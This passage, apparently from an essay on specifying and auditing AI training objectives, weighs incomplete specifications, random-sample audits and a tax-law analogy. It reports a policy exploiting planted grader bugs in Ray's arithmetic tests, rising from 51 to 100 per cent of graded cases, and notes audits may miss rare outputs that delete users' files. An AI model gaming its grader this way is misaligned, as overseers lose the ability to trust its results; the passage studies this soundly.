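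Lahiri acknowledges that most results so far concern small, isolated functions, whereas real software has side effects, changing state and many dependencies. It isn't clear what a postcondition for a machine learning pipeline should specify.

Another approach is to accept an incomplete specification and repair it over time, as societies do with their laws. No tax code anticipates every scheme for avoiding tax, but most tax systems work tolerably well because inspectors audit some returns, courts decide cases that the drafters never considered, and legislators close loopholes after people start to use them. By this standard, a specification can have gaps as long as developers find and fix each one before the policy exploits it too widely.

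Auditors can look for exploits in a random sample of accepted answers instead of checking every one. If an exploit accounts for 1 per cent of accepted answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. An exploit has to be fairly common to have much effect on the average result, and by then an audit is likely to catch it, as long as the auditors can recognise it.

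The comparison with law is too comforting about speed. Taxpayers usually take months or years to spread a new scheme, while a training run can produce and reinforce thousands of answers in a day. In Ray's arithmetic tests, candidate exploits made up 51 per cent of the graded cases at first and 100 per cent after one round of modifying the ones that had worked. Ray had planted the bugs, so real exploits may take longer to find. But a more capable policy will search faster, and human auditors won't speed up to match.

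Sampling is also likely to miss rare outputs that do great harm. If one accepted program in 10,000 deletes a user's files, an audit of 300 accepted programs has about a 3 per cent chance of including one that does.
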